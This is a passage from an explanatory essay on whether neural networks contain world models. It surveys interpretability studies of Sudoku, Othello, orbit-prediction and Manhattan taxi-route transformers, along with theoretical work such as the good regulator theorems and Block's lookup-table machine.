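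The last layer contains 91 neurons that detect when a cell has only one possible digit left. Seventy-one cells have one such neuron and ten have two. When a neuron detects this, it raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about the same amount. By then the right digit nearly always scores higher than the other eight, so the neuron mainly makes the network fill that cell next.

A person could describe all 91 neurons in one line: "For every cell, if only one digit is possible, support that cell." But the network's weights contain the rule 91 times. When two cells each had one possible digit left, switching off the neurons for one cell greatly reduced the probability of filling that cell and slightly raised the other cell's score. The neurons are copies of a rule in that someone who understands one can predict what the rest do, but by the common-cause test they aren't one reused component.

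Evans's prediction about learning applies here too. If the central cell never had only one possible digit in the training puzzles, a network that had to learn a separate detector for each cell probably couldn't recognize that situation there later. This network may have learned its detectors separately, since ten cells have two neurons each, but the study didn't test this.

Language models may also duplicate rules for arithmetic. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models used separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. On paper, one instruction covers every column. Similarly, a short rule generates all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal in Othello, though Othello-GPT detects them with hundreds of neurons. The shortest description of what a network does can be much shorter than the description of how it does it, so anyone making a claim about brevity has to specify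 which description they mean.

### Which language, and which machine?

Description length also depends on the language. The table above favoured the list for single digits, but a programming language with a built-in "+" could express addition in one symbol. Grünwald explains that the choice of language matters less for long data, because the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. A constant of a few hundred symbols doesn't matter for 10²⁰ sums, but it could easily decide the comparison for 100.

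This guarantee doesn't directly apply to networks. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), a two-part code is universal only if its class of models can express any computation. A transformer can't express every computation in a single pass because it has a fixed number of layers.

The length of a trained network is also hard to measure. Llama3-8B has about eight billion weights, and there are only about half a million sums with answers below 1,000, so its size doesn't rule out a memorized list. The number of bits depends on how precisely we record each weight. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, avoid choosing a precision by imagining that Alice sends Bob the labels for a set of images they both have. Alice and Bob start with identical networks. Alice sends the labels in blocks and encodes each block using the predictions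 of a network trained on the earlier blocks. Bob trains his network in the same way, so he ends up with the same trained network without Alice sending any weights.

The researchers subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network and treat the difference as a measure of what the network had to learn. On two standard sets of small photographs, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. This supports the link between compression and generalization, but the measure is one number for a whole network, so it can't show whether a particular ability depends on a rule or a list.

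A procedure that is short on paper can also be awkward for a particular machine. A language model that writes a sum from left to right has to produce the leading digit first, but the carry procedure reaches that digit last. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) points out that the leading digit can depend on a chain of carries from the other end. For example, the answer to 555 + 444 starts with 9, but the answer to 555 + 445 starts with 1. A network that has to answer in one pass, like Othello-GPT, needs a parallel method, even if that takes more components.

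A model can need fewer components if it writes out its steps. In the experiments in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models continued column-by-column additions in which every line recorded two digits, the incoming carry, the result and the outgoing carry. A model that works this way can read the carry from the previous line and apply the same weights to each column in turn, so it doesn't need a separate component for each column.

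Smaller changes to the format can also matter. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that, in models trained from scratch on addition, how the text is divided into tokens determines whether periodic representations of numbers develop. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication learned an explicit representation of the carry when a space came before each digit of the answer. The model stored the carry for the next digit at the position of the space.

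Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about multiplication. The models they studied learned the first and last digits of a product more easily than the middle ones, and learned patterns that depend on few input tokens before more complicated ones. Deng and colleagues think that such models learn increasingly complex shortcuts instead of the algorithm. The two results are compatible, because a network may learn a compact procedure in one format and a collection of shortcuts in another.

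### Short rules that are false and long models that are true

A short model can still be wrong. "Every month has 30 days" is shorter than an accurate calendar but wrong about eight of the twelve months. A two-part code needs extra bits to correct those errors, but only if they occur in the data. The rule that a ruler in a photograph indicates cancer is also very short, and it worked well on the images the network learned it from.

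Grünwald defends the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data, without assuming that the world is simple. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is exponential, and we describe it with polynomials. With few measurements, this strategy selects a simple polynomial, which is false but predicts better than a complicated one fitted to the same points. As measurements accumulate, it selects longer polynomials that come closer to the true curve.

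Some domains also have too little regularity for any accurate model to be short. The streets of an old town may follow no pattern, so a map of them can't be much shorter than a list of every street and the junctions it connects. If the town has 1,000 junctions joined by 1,500 stretches of street, the map needs about 1,500 entries. But those entries are enough to find a route from any junction to any other, and there are 999,000 such trips.

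## Do modularity and transfer to new tasks mark the difference?

A map of the old town is also easier to update than a list of routes. If the council closes a street, we cross it off the map, and every route we plan from then on avoids it. If we start to prefer quiet routes to short ones, we change how we choose routes and keep the same map. With a list of 999,000 ready-made routes, either change could mean rewriting thousands of them. So perhaps a model is a structure whose parts we can change separately. A system with such a model should also need little training for a new task in the same domain, since it already has most of what the task requires.

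### Rooms and cubicles

Herbert Simon gave an influential account of modularity in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. Several days later, the whole building has almost the same temperature.

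Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. For a row of four cubicles, two in room A and two in room B, the rates look like this:

```
         A1      A2      B1      B2
  A1     –      large    0       0
  A2    large    –      small    0
  B1     0      small    –      large
  B2     0       0      large    –
```

The large rates form a block for each room, and every rate outside the blocks is below a small number ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

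Independent parts are much easier to adjust. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average drops to about 500, because each dial can be set separately.

Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he believed that many natural ones are. In his economic example, most industries depend strongly on only a few others, but consumption has strong links to most of the economy. His heat flow example is unusually convenient because the rates stay the same at any temperature. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that non-linearity is a problem for Simon's view, and neural networks are non-linear. Changing one neuron may have no effect on another for most inputs, but a large effect when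 the change pushes a ReLU's input above zero.

### A law, an object or a goal

A program that predicts the planets' movements from Newton's law might contain the law in one line and the masses, positions and velocities in a table. A separate routine might use the predictions to decide when a spacecraft should leave for Mars. We could change the law, add a planet or choose a different destination without rewriting the rest. An orrery, a clockwork planetary model, is less flexible. We can replace the gears for Mars without touching those for Jupiter, but no part corresponds to the Sun's mass. To show the effect of a heavier Sun, someone would have to work out the new orbits and rebuild the mechanism for every planet.

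However, a look-up table of past positions is more decomposable than either of them, because we can change the entry for Mars on one date without affecting any other entry. Ptolemy's circles for Mars are also separate from his circles for Jupiter. Separate parts are therefore not enough to distinguish a model from a list. The table fails the common-cause test, because it has no single part for the Sun's mass that affects all the entries. A useful criterion has to include that test and also require different parts for different regularities.

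Researchers could test a network for modularity by looking for components that represent the law, the Sun's mass and the current goal, and editing them one at a time. If they increase the Sun's mass, the predicted orbits should match those in a simulation with a heavier Sun, whatever the network is using them for. They should then combine the edits, because in a non-linear system, changes that work separately may interfere with each other. The *MetaOthello* networks passed part of such a test, since one format for the board worked with several sets of rules.

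### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clearest comparison so far involves very small networks. On the website Picbreeder, users bred pictures by choosing one or more from a set of 15 as parents of the next generation. A small neural network drew each picture by computing every point's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

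Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied a Picbreeder network that draws a skull. They trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. The two skulls look identical.

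Each neuron also has a value at every point, so its activity can be shown as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and continues through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output.

The researchers then varied individual weights. In the evolved network, changing one weight smoothly opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink while most of the picture stayed symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways and almost always broke its symmetry.

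Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate pieces handle what should be one regularity, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They see the same fracture in Othello-GPT's rule for A4. They also distinguish factoring from compression, since the shortest description of a single skull, whose jaw never moves, might have no separate setting for the jaw.

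The researchers chose which weights to show, trying to present both networks at their best, but they also published the results for all the weights, so readers can check whether the examples were selective. The trained network might still have tidy factors that no single neuron or weight reveals. Kumar and colleagues tried other ways of dividing up the activations, and also changed many weights at once in random directions, but the disorder remained. This makes hidden factors less likely but doesn't rule them out, since researchers at first missed Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours".

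A bigger problem is that the two networks had different histories. Picbreeder's users chose among variations, so a network was more likely to have descendants if small changes to it produced interesting pictures. The other network only had to copy one fixed image, which contained no information about how a jaw moves. The comparison shows that very differently organized networks can produce identical outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as matching on observations but differing under intervention. The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent always produces fractured networks, and Kumar and colleagues wonder whether training on a huge number of skulls would lead a network to unify its two halves.

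Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, have since obtained tidier networks by gradient descent. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and penalized the first network when its activations were hard to compress. A network that learned to draw a butterfly under this penalty had more regular internal patterns. With the best version of the method, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a circle with 97 positions) needed about a twelfth as many training steps before it could solve problems it hadn't seen. But transformers can learn to solve these problems without the penalty, and regular activations don't guarantee that we can adjust a network's parts separately.

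In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether good organization helps when a network learns something new. Their simplest example is the V-shaped function y = |x|. They built some networks by hand to treat both sides of the V alike and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly trained the networks further, to a different slope and back, using only points on the right. Afterwards, the hand-built networks were much more accurate than the others on the left. Picbreeder's networks had a similar advantage when the researchers trained them further on part of an image.

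Even a well-organized network could break, however, if the new slope was too different from the old one. A small calculation shows how tuning can do damage. Suppose a network computes

y = k(R(ax) + R(−bx))

where R is a ReLU and k, a and b all start at 1. The weight k controls the slope on both sides, so changing only k to 1.2 would make the whole V steeper. But gradient descent on points to the right also changes a, which affects only that side. If the steps are very small, k and a rise together until each is √1.2, or about 1.095. The slope on the right is then 1.2, as intended, but on the left it is only 1.095. The network had a single weight for the slope of the whole V, yet tuning still made the V lopsided.

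### Kepler, Newton and a network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used tuning to look for world models in larger networks. They drew an analogy with astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which allowed very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from general laws of motion and gravitation. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Newton's laws also apply to cannonballs, tides and satellite launches, which Kepler's ellipses were not meant to explain. A network that predicts orbits well may have learned only the shapes of the orbits, as Kepler did, or the general laws behind them, as Newton did.

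Vafa and colleagues' test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network tends to generalize from only a few examples. Researchers invent a small task whose correct outputs depend only on the state of the supposed world model. They tune the network on a few examples, record its outputs for new inputs, and repeat this with many other invented tasks. If the network relies on that state, its outputs should be the same for two inputs in the same state and often differ for inputs in different states.

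For the orbits, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the Sun's, so in Simon's terms they treated a nearly decomposable system as fully decomposable. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then tuned it on 100 tasks, with 100 examples each, whose answers were simple functions of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The tuned transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

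They also had the transformer predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². After tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found five different formulas for five samples of the transformer's predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true states, the program found Newton's law in all five samples.

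Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaved as if it had a different law for each sample. The comparison shows that its predictions didn't follow Newton's law. The evidence for five separate laws is weaker, because all five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of one tuned network. If those predictions were simply poor, the search could have found a different accidental pattern in each sample.

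In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned their arrangement only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't reliably compute distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. They also varied how many past positions each network could use.

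Newton's law requires only two. If Δt is a short interval between observations and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + g(Δt)²

In a network that could use only two positions, linear probes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force. In a network that could use 100, they recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. Probes for the ellipse in the first network and for the force in the second were less accurate, at about 90%. The 100-position network also made better long-range predictions, because its method was less sensitive to noise.

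It seems right to say that this network had a world model, since an ellipse describes the whole orbit with a few numbers. Liu and colleagues call it a Keplerian world model. They suspect that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but their evidence comes from probing the networks, not from tuning them on new tasks. The Sun's mass was also the same throughout their data, so neither network needed to represent it separately from the law of gravity.

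### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to simpler worlds. In one, a walker moves along a line of two to five positions. Networks trained on the walker's moves did well on the test for the shortest lines and worse for longer ones, even though every move they predicted on the five-position line was legal.

For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and tuned networks on 100 examples at a time. They scored how consistently a network gave the same answer for the same board and how well it distinguished different boards. A score of 1 was perfect, and 0 was no better than chance. A transformer previously trained to predict legal moves, which it did 99.9% of the time, scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had made the network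 worse at distinguishing boards.

The trained transformer seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. It scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. Networks tuned to reproduce the board itself often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This fits their original training, which had rewarded them only for predicting moves.

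These results may be consistent with the probes that could read nearly every square from Othello-GPT, because a probe can read the board from whichever layer holds it, while tuning uses whatever information reduces the error fastest. Othello-GPT computes the board first and the legal moves afterwards, so in a similar network, a new output attached to the last layer might use the legal moves more readily than the board.

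The transformer could also use information about the board when a task called for it. After tuning to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without earlier training. The probe's scores depend on the amount of tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose to 0.85, while its consistency score fell to 0.58.

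### When a network fails to transfer

A network may have a model and still fail to use it. In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave planets' positions and ten force values per solar system to three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to fill in the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, though all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked. They may not have recognized that it applied, or may have applied it badly.

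Tuning could also cause a failure to transfer, as the lopsided V shows. Vafa and colleagues gave other methods the true states to check that the tasks were solvable, but that check doesn't show whether tuning would preserve a law that a transformer already contained. Researchers could test this by building Newton's law into a transformer and tuning it in the same way. If that transformer failed too, the first network's failure would be weak evidence that it lacked a model. Successful transfer is better evidence, provided an untrained network can't learn the new task equally well from the same examples.

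Even a system that really is entangled may contain a model. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of features rather than single features, yet animals use it to plan. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people develop unified representations by learning things in a sensible order and later reorganizing what they know, but this is speculation, and their experiments didn't involve brains.

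Climate models are entangled in another way. Modellers adjust uncertain quantities, such as how readily clouds produce rain, until the whole model matches observations. An error in one part can then cancel an error in another, so a more accurate treatment of clouds may make the results worse until someone readjusts the rest. This is a serious inconvenience, but people still regard these programs as models of the climate.

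A modular system can also be wrong. If we changed r² to r³ in the program that predicts the planets, it would be just as modular, but its planets would eventually drift away from the Sun or spiral into it. We could correct the mistake by changing one digit. A network that predicted orbits accurately might be much harder to adapt to a heavier Sun if its information about gravity were spread over thousands of weights that also did other things. Such a network could still have a world model by Li and colleagues' definition, which requires neither separate parts nor success on new tasks.

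## Can behaviour alone show whether there is a model?

Li and colleagues' definition concerns a network's activations, so only someone who can look inside the network can apply it. Outsiders usually see only what a system does. They might argue that a system that succeeds at enough tasks must contain a model of its world, or that a system that makes certain mistakes can't contain an accurate one. Researchers have been trying to prove versions of the first claim since at least 1970. Evidence for the second claim includes a network that nearly always chose legal turns in Manhattan but seemed to have a very inaccurate street map.

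### Every good regulator

An influential argument from success to a model concerns regulators, which are devices or creatures that keep something under control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system in some state s and a regulator that responds with an action r. Together, the state and the action determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, s includes the bird's flight, r is what happens in the hunter's brain, and z is where the shot goes. A regulator is optimal, on their definition, if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measured this variation by its entropy,

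H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a regulator responds to the same state sometimes with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these actions have different outcomes. It isn't optimal, because its outcomes would vary less if it chose the action with the more common outcome more often. An optimal regulator can therefore alternate only between actions that have the same outcome, and a simpler regulator would do just as well by always choosing one of them. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one response to each state, so its actions follow a mapping h from states to actions. Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of the system if its actions follow such a mapping.

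The proof assumes little more than fixed probabilities for the system's states, but it establishes very little. Suppose that keeping a window shut holds a room at a constant temperature whatever the weather. The rule "always keep the window shut" is then optimal, and it maps every kind of weather to the same response, so by this standard it is a model of the weather. The outcome doesn't have to be desirable. If a boiler keeps a house at exactly 45 degrees all year, the temperature has zero entropy. The ball catcher's rule about the angle of gaze would also qualify as a model, as would any list with one response for each situation.

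The title also overstates the theorem. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models, although these are all needlessly complex. They also remark that someone could seemingly make almost any claim true, including their own title, by adjusting its definitions.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. An agent is a good regulator here if, from at least one starting point, the agent and its environment together stay within an acceptable range forever. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with new input. For example, if a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, an observer might interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is in the lower part of that range.

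However, the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones to the same system. Virgo and colleagues accept both consequences and use the first to explain why researchers have built many artificial creatures that do their jobs with no apparent model. On this view, the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but whether a system has a model depends partly on how someone chooses to describe it.

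### Reading probabilities from choices

An agent that can pursue many goals reveals much more about its surroundings than a regulator with a single goal, which reveals little. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if such an agent is sufficiently capable, we can infer from its choices how its environment works, to within a known margin of error.

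The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P_ss′(a). The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

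Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂_ss′(a) of each probability, with

|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives a procedure for finding these estimates, in effect by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, a robot might have access to a button that opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. An experimenter wants to know this number without watching the door or looking inside the robot. They give the robot a task that involves pressing the button ten times, returning to the button after each press. If the robot first steps left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most k times. If it first steps right, it succeeds only if the door opens more than k times.

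The experimenter repeats the question with different values of k and records only the first step. When k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so the best choice is to step right. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so the best choice is left. An optimal robot therefore switches from right to left at 7, and the experimenter estimates the probability as 7/10. Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would have produced the same switch, but longer tasks narrow the range.

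The procedure also works with fairly incompetent agents. If the robot succeeds only half as often as an optimal one (δ = 0.5), the formula still guarantees an error of at most about 0.2 with ten presses and 0.02 with a thousand. Repeating the procedure for every action and every pair of states produces a complete table of probabilities that could be used to simulate the environment. The table is a model in a stronger sense than Li and colleagues require, because it covers how the state changes.

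Richens and colleagues largely avoid the usual doubt about whether a model was already in the agent or was created by the probe, because their procedure is the same for every agent and environment and isn't trained on the right answers. Any information it extracts about the door must therefore come from the robot's choices.

They also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, the average error of the extracted model fell at about the rate given by the formula. This result is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

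The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. A robot that can press one of two buttons once needs to know only which is more likely to open the door. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices that put no useful limits on the individual probabilities. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Othello-GPT either, because that network predicts moves without pursuing goals.

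*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the other assumptions, extending the result to agents that can't see the whole state, that choose partly at random, or that have less general abilities. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) identifies a limit. Where an agent isn't competent, a false model can explain its choices as well as the true one, so nobody can recover the true one from the choices alone. General agents are typically close to optimal only at bottlenecks and other critical points. For example, a courier's choices might show precisely how often the only bridge in town is closed but almost nothing about the side streets.

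Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. They conclude that any general agent must learn a world model. But the proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies both to a robot that plans with a table of probabilities and to one that runs on thousands of heuristics, provided both are competent at the same goals. Heuristics that serve enough goals therefore encode a model. If so, we can't deny that a general agent contains information about how its world works just because it has only heuristics.

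### A table with every answer

Richens and colleagues note that they have shown only that the model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that makes no use at all of the model encoded in its choices.

Block's hypothetical machine can hold any typed conversation that lasts up to an hour. The number of such conversations is finite, so a very large team of programmers could in principle write down all those in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each later sentence, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but the programmers thought of all its replies,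 including any clever puns, and Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster.

Block was arguing against the view that the ability to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. We can't judge that person's own chess ability from the brilliant moves they play. Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds processed information quite differently from ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. If that is right, the machine is no longer a case where judging by behaviour alone would mislead us.

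The objection is easier to assess for world models than for intelligence, because we can say exactly what a table would lack. Suppose we give the robot at the sticky door a table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. This robot makes the same choices as a second robot that stores the number 0.7 and plans with it, so the bets produce the same estimate for both. Then the door gets stickier, and the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4. We can update the second robot by changing one number. In the table, the first step in the ten-press task has to change for k = 4, 5 and 6, and every task with a different number of presses needs changes too. The table encodes the probability but has no shared state variable or parameter for it, so it fails the common-cause test.

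No real network can be a complete table of this kind. If an hour's conversation contained 1,000 words and there were only two sensible choices for each word, there would be about 10³⁰¹ conversations to list, far more than any network has weights. So when a network of limited size succeeds in an enormous variety of situations, we can infer that it reuses something across them. We couldn't infer this from its success alone. But we still have to look inside the network to tell whether it is reusing a stored probability, a map or a few thousand overlapping rules of thumb.

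### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Failure might seem to be better evidence, since a system with an accurate map shouldn't try to drive down streets that don't exist. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, but the transformers were given only the routes. Some were trained on shortest paths, others on shortest paths with random variations, and others on random walks.

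All the networks chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time. The one trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest path between new pairs of places 97% of the time. From these results alone, the networks seem to have learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to explain why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that gives every column the same probability would propose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board. It can propose an illegal move only when a column is full.

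They therefore designed tests that look further ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, some continuation, possibly a long one, will be legal after only one of them, and the network should recognize the difference. The network trained on random walks was nearly perfect at telling different places apart. But it treated two routes to the same place alike only about half the time, and the other networks did so at most 10% of the time.

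The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They generated 6,400 routes and added new streets only when a route couldn't otherwise make sense. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

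Finally, Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each move, they had a set chance of replacing the network's choice with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability. When this chance was 10%, the networks trained on shortest paths completed no more than 6% of routes validly. The network trained on random walks still performed well at that level, but completed only 51% of routes validly when the chance was 75%. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

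An incoherent map would explain these results, but so would an accurate map used by a driver who sometimes loses track of where they are. A driver who mistakes one corner for another will try turns that are possible at the other corner. Anyone who draws a map from those turns without knowing about the mistake will include streets that don't exist. The comparison with random errors doesn't exclude this explanation, because a lost driver's errors aren't random.

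### Inside the same network

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas tested these explanations by examining the activations of the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average. The result is a direction in the activations, which they call the intersection's feature. They then located the taxi on new rides by comparing activations with these averages, and for 99.6% of intersections they were right at least 90% of the time.

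To find out whether the network uses these features, they made it behave as if the taxi had teleported. They picked two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. When the taxi arrived at the first, they subtracted its feature from the activations and added the feature of the second. In 93% of 200 sampled cases, the network then chose the move that leads from the second intersection to the destination. It never chose this move without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when they used the features of random intersections.

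A map also needs to show how places connect, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas tested for streets in two ways. First, they inserted the feature of an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which other feature grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the feature of the correct next intersection, and for 93.3% the correct feature was among the top five. Second, they trained a linear probe for each direction of travel to predict the next intersection from the activations during a ride. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they hadn't been trained on.

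These results are hard to reconcile with a thoroughly incoherent map. The evidence is weaker for streets than for intersections, because even the better of the two tests missed about one street in nine and relied on a probe. The features also contain the intersections' latitude and longitude, but the researchers report no evidence that the network uses these coordinates.

The network computes the taxi's position from its own recent estimates, much as an update rule would, instead of recomputing it from the list of moves each time. In rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers could locate the taxi 99.8% of the time. This fell to 14.8% when they removed information about position from the earlier steps. Keeping the latest estimate raised it to 60%, and keeping the last six raised it to 91.7%.

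The network chooses among legal moves using what the researchers call a goal compass, a circular pattern in its activations that represents the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a new direction, the taxi's course over the next 12 moves was typically within about 18 degrees of that direction. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23% of the most distant destinations, down from 94%.

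The compass is a good example of a heuristic that takes a state as input. The rule is to prefer, among the legal moves, one that points towards the destination. This is simple and widely useful, but it can lead a driver into a dead end. The network combines the rule with a detailed map, so finding the rule is no reason to doubt that the network has the map.

### Why an accurate map can look incoherent

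The network's mistakes come mainly from the way it stores the intersections. It has features for more than 4,500 of them, but most of the variation among these features fits into 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Usually the signal for the current intersection is strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. When that signal weakens, the feature for another intersection can become more active, and the network may then choose a move that is legal only there.

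The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1% of the total in rides like those the network trained on, but 5.4% in the rides used to draw the incoherent map, where destinations were much further away. More than half of the illegal moves happened in these positions.

Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. The inductive bias probe had suggested that networks group boards or places by their legal next moves, which seemed to be a sign that they had learned less than the full state. This network groups intersections that way but also has features for individual ones, and the grouping makes mistakes about them less harmful.

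If the weak signal is to blame, strengthening it should help. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas added the feature for the correct intersection after every move. The proportion of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their rerun of the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This shows that the network can use its map better when it has better information about where it is. But more than a quarter of those detours still failed, so the map may have errors too. The researchers also had to supply the correct position themselves, so they helped the network with the task it was bad at.

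They found a similar explanation for the test with two routes to the same place. In all 146 pairs they examined, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection, including the 94 that failed the test. The network went wrong later, during long continuations. When the researchers moved the destination further away for 60 pairs without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

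A high score on this test can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.40, although fewer than 2% of its rides avoided an illegal move. A network can give two routes the same continuations because it is wrong about both.

### Networks that had learned much less

The networks trained on shortest paths are a different matter. *World Modeling in Transformers* compares them with the random-walk network:

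| Training routes | Intersections located with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection found by probes | Error when following an altered compass | Rides without an illegal move | Successful detours |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with variations | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
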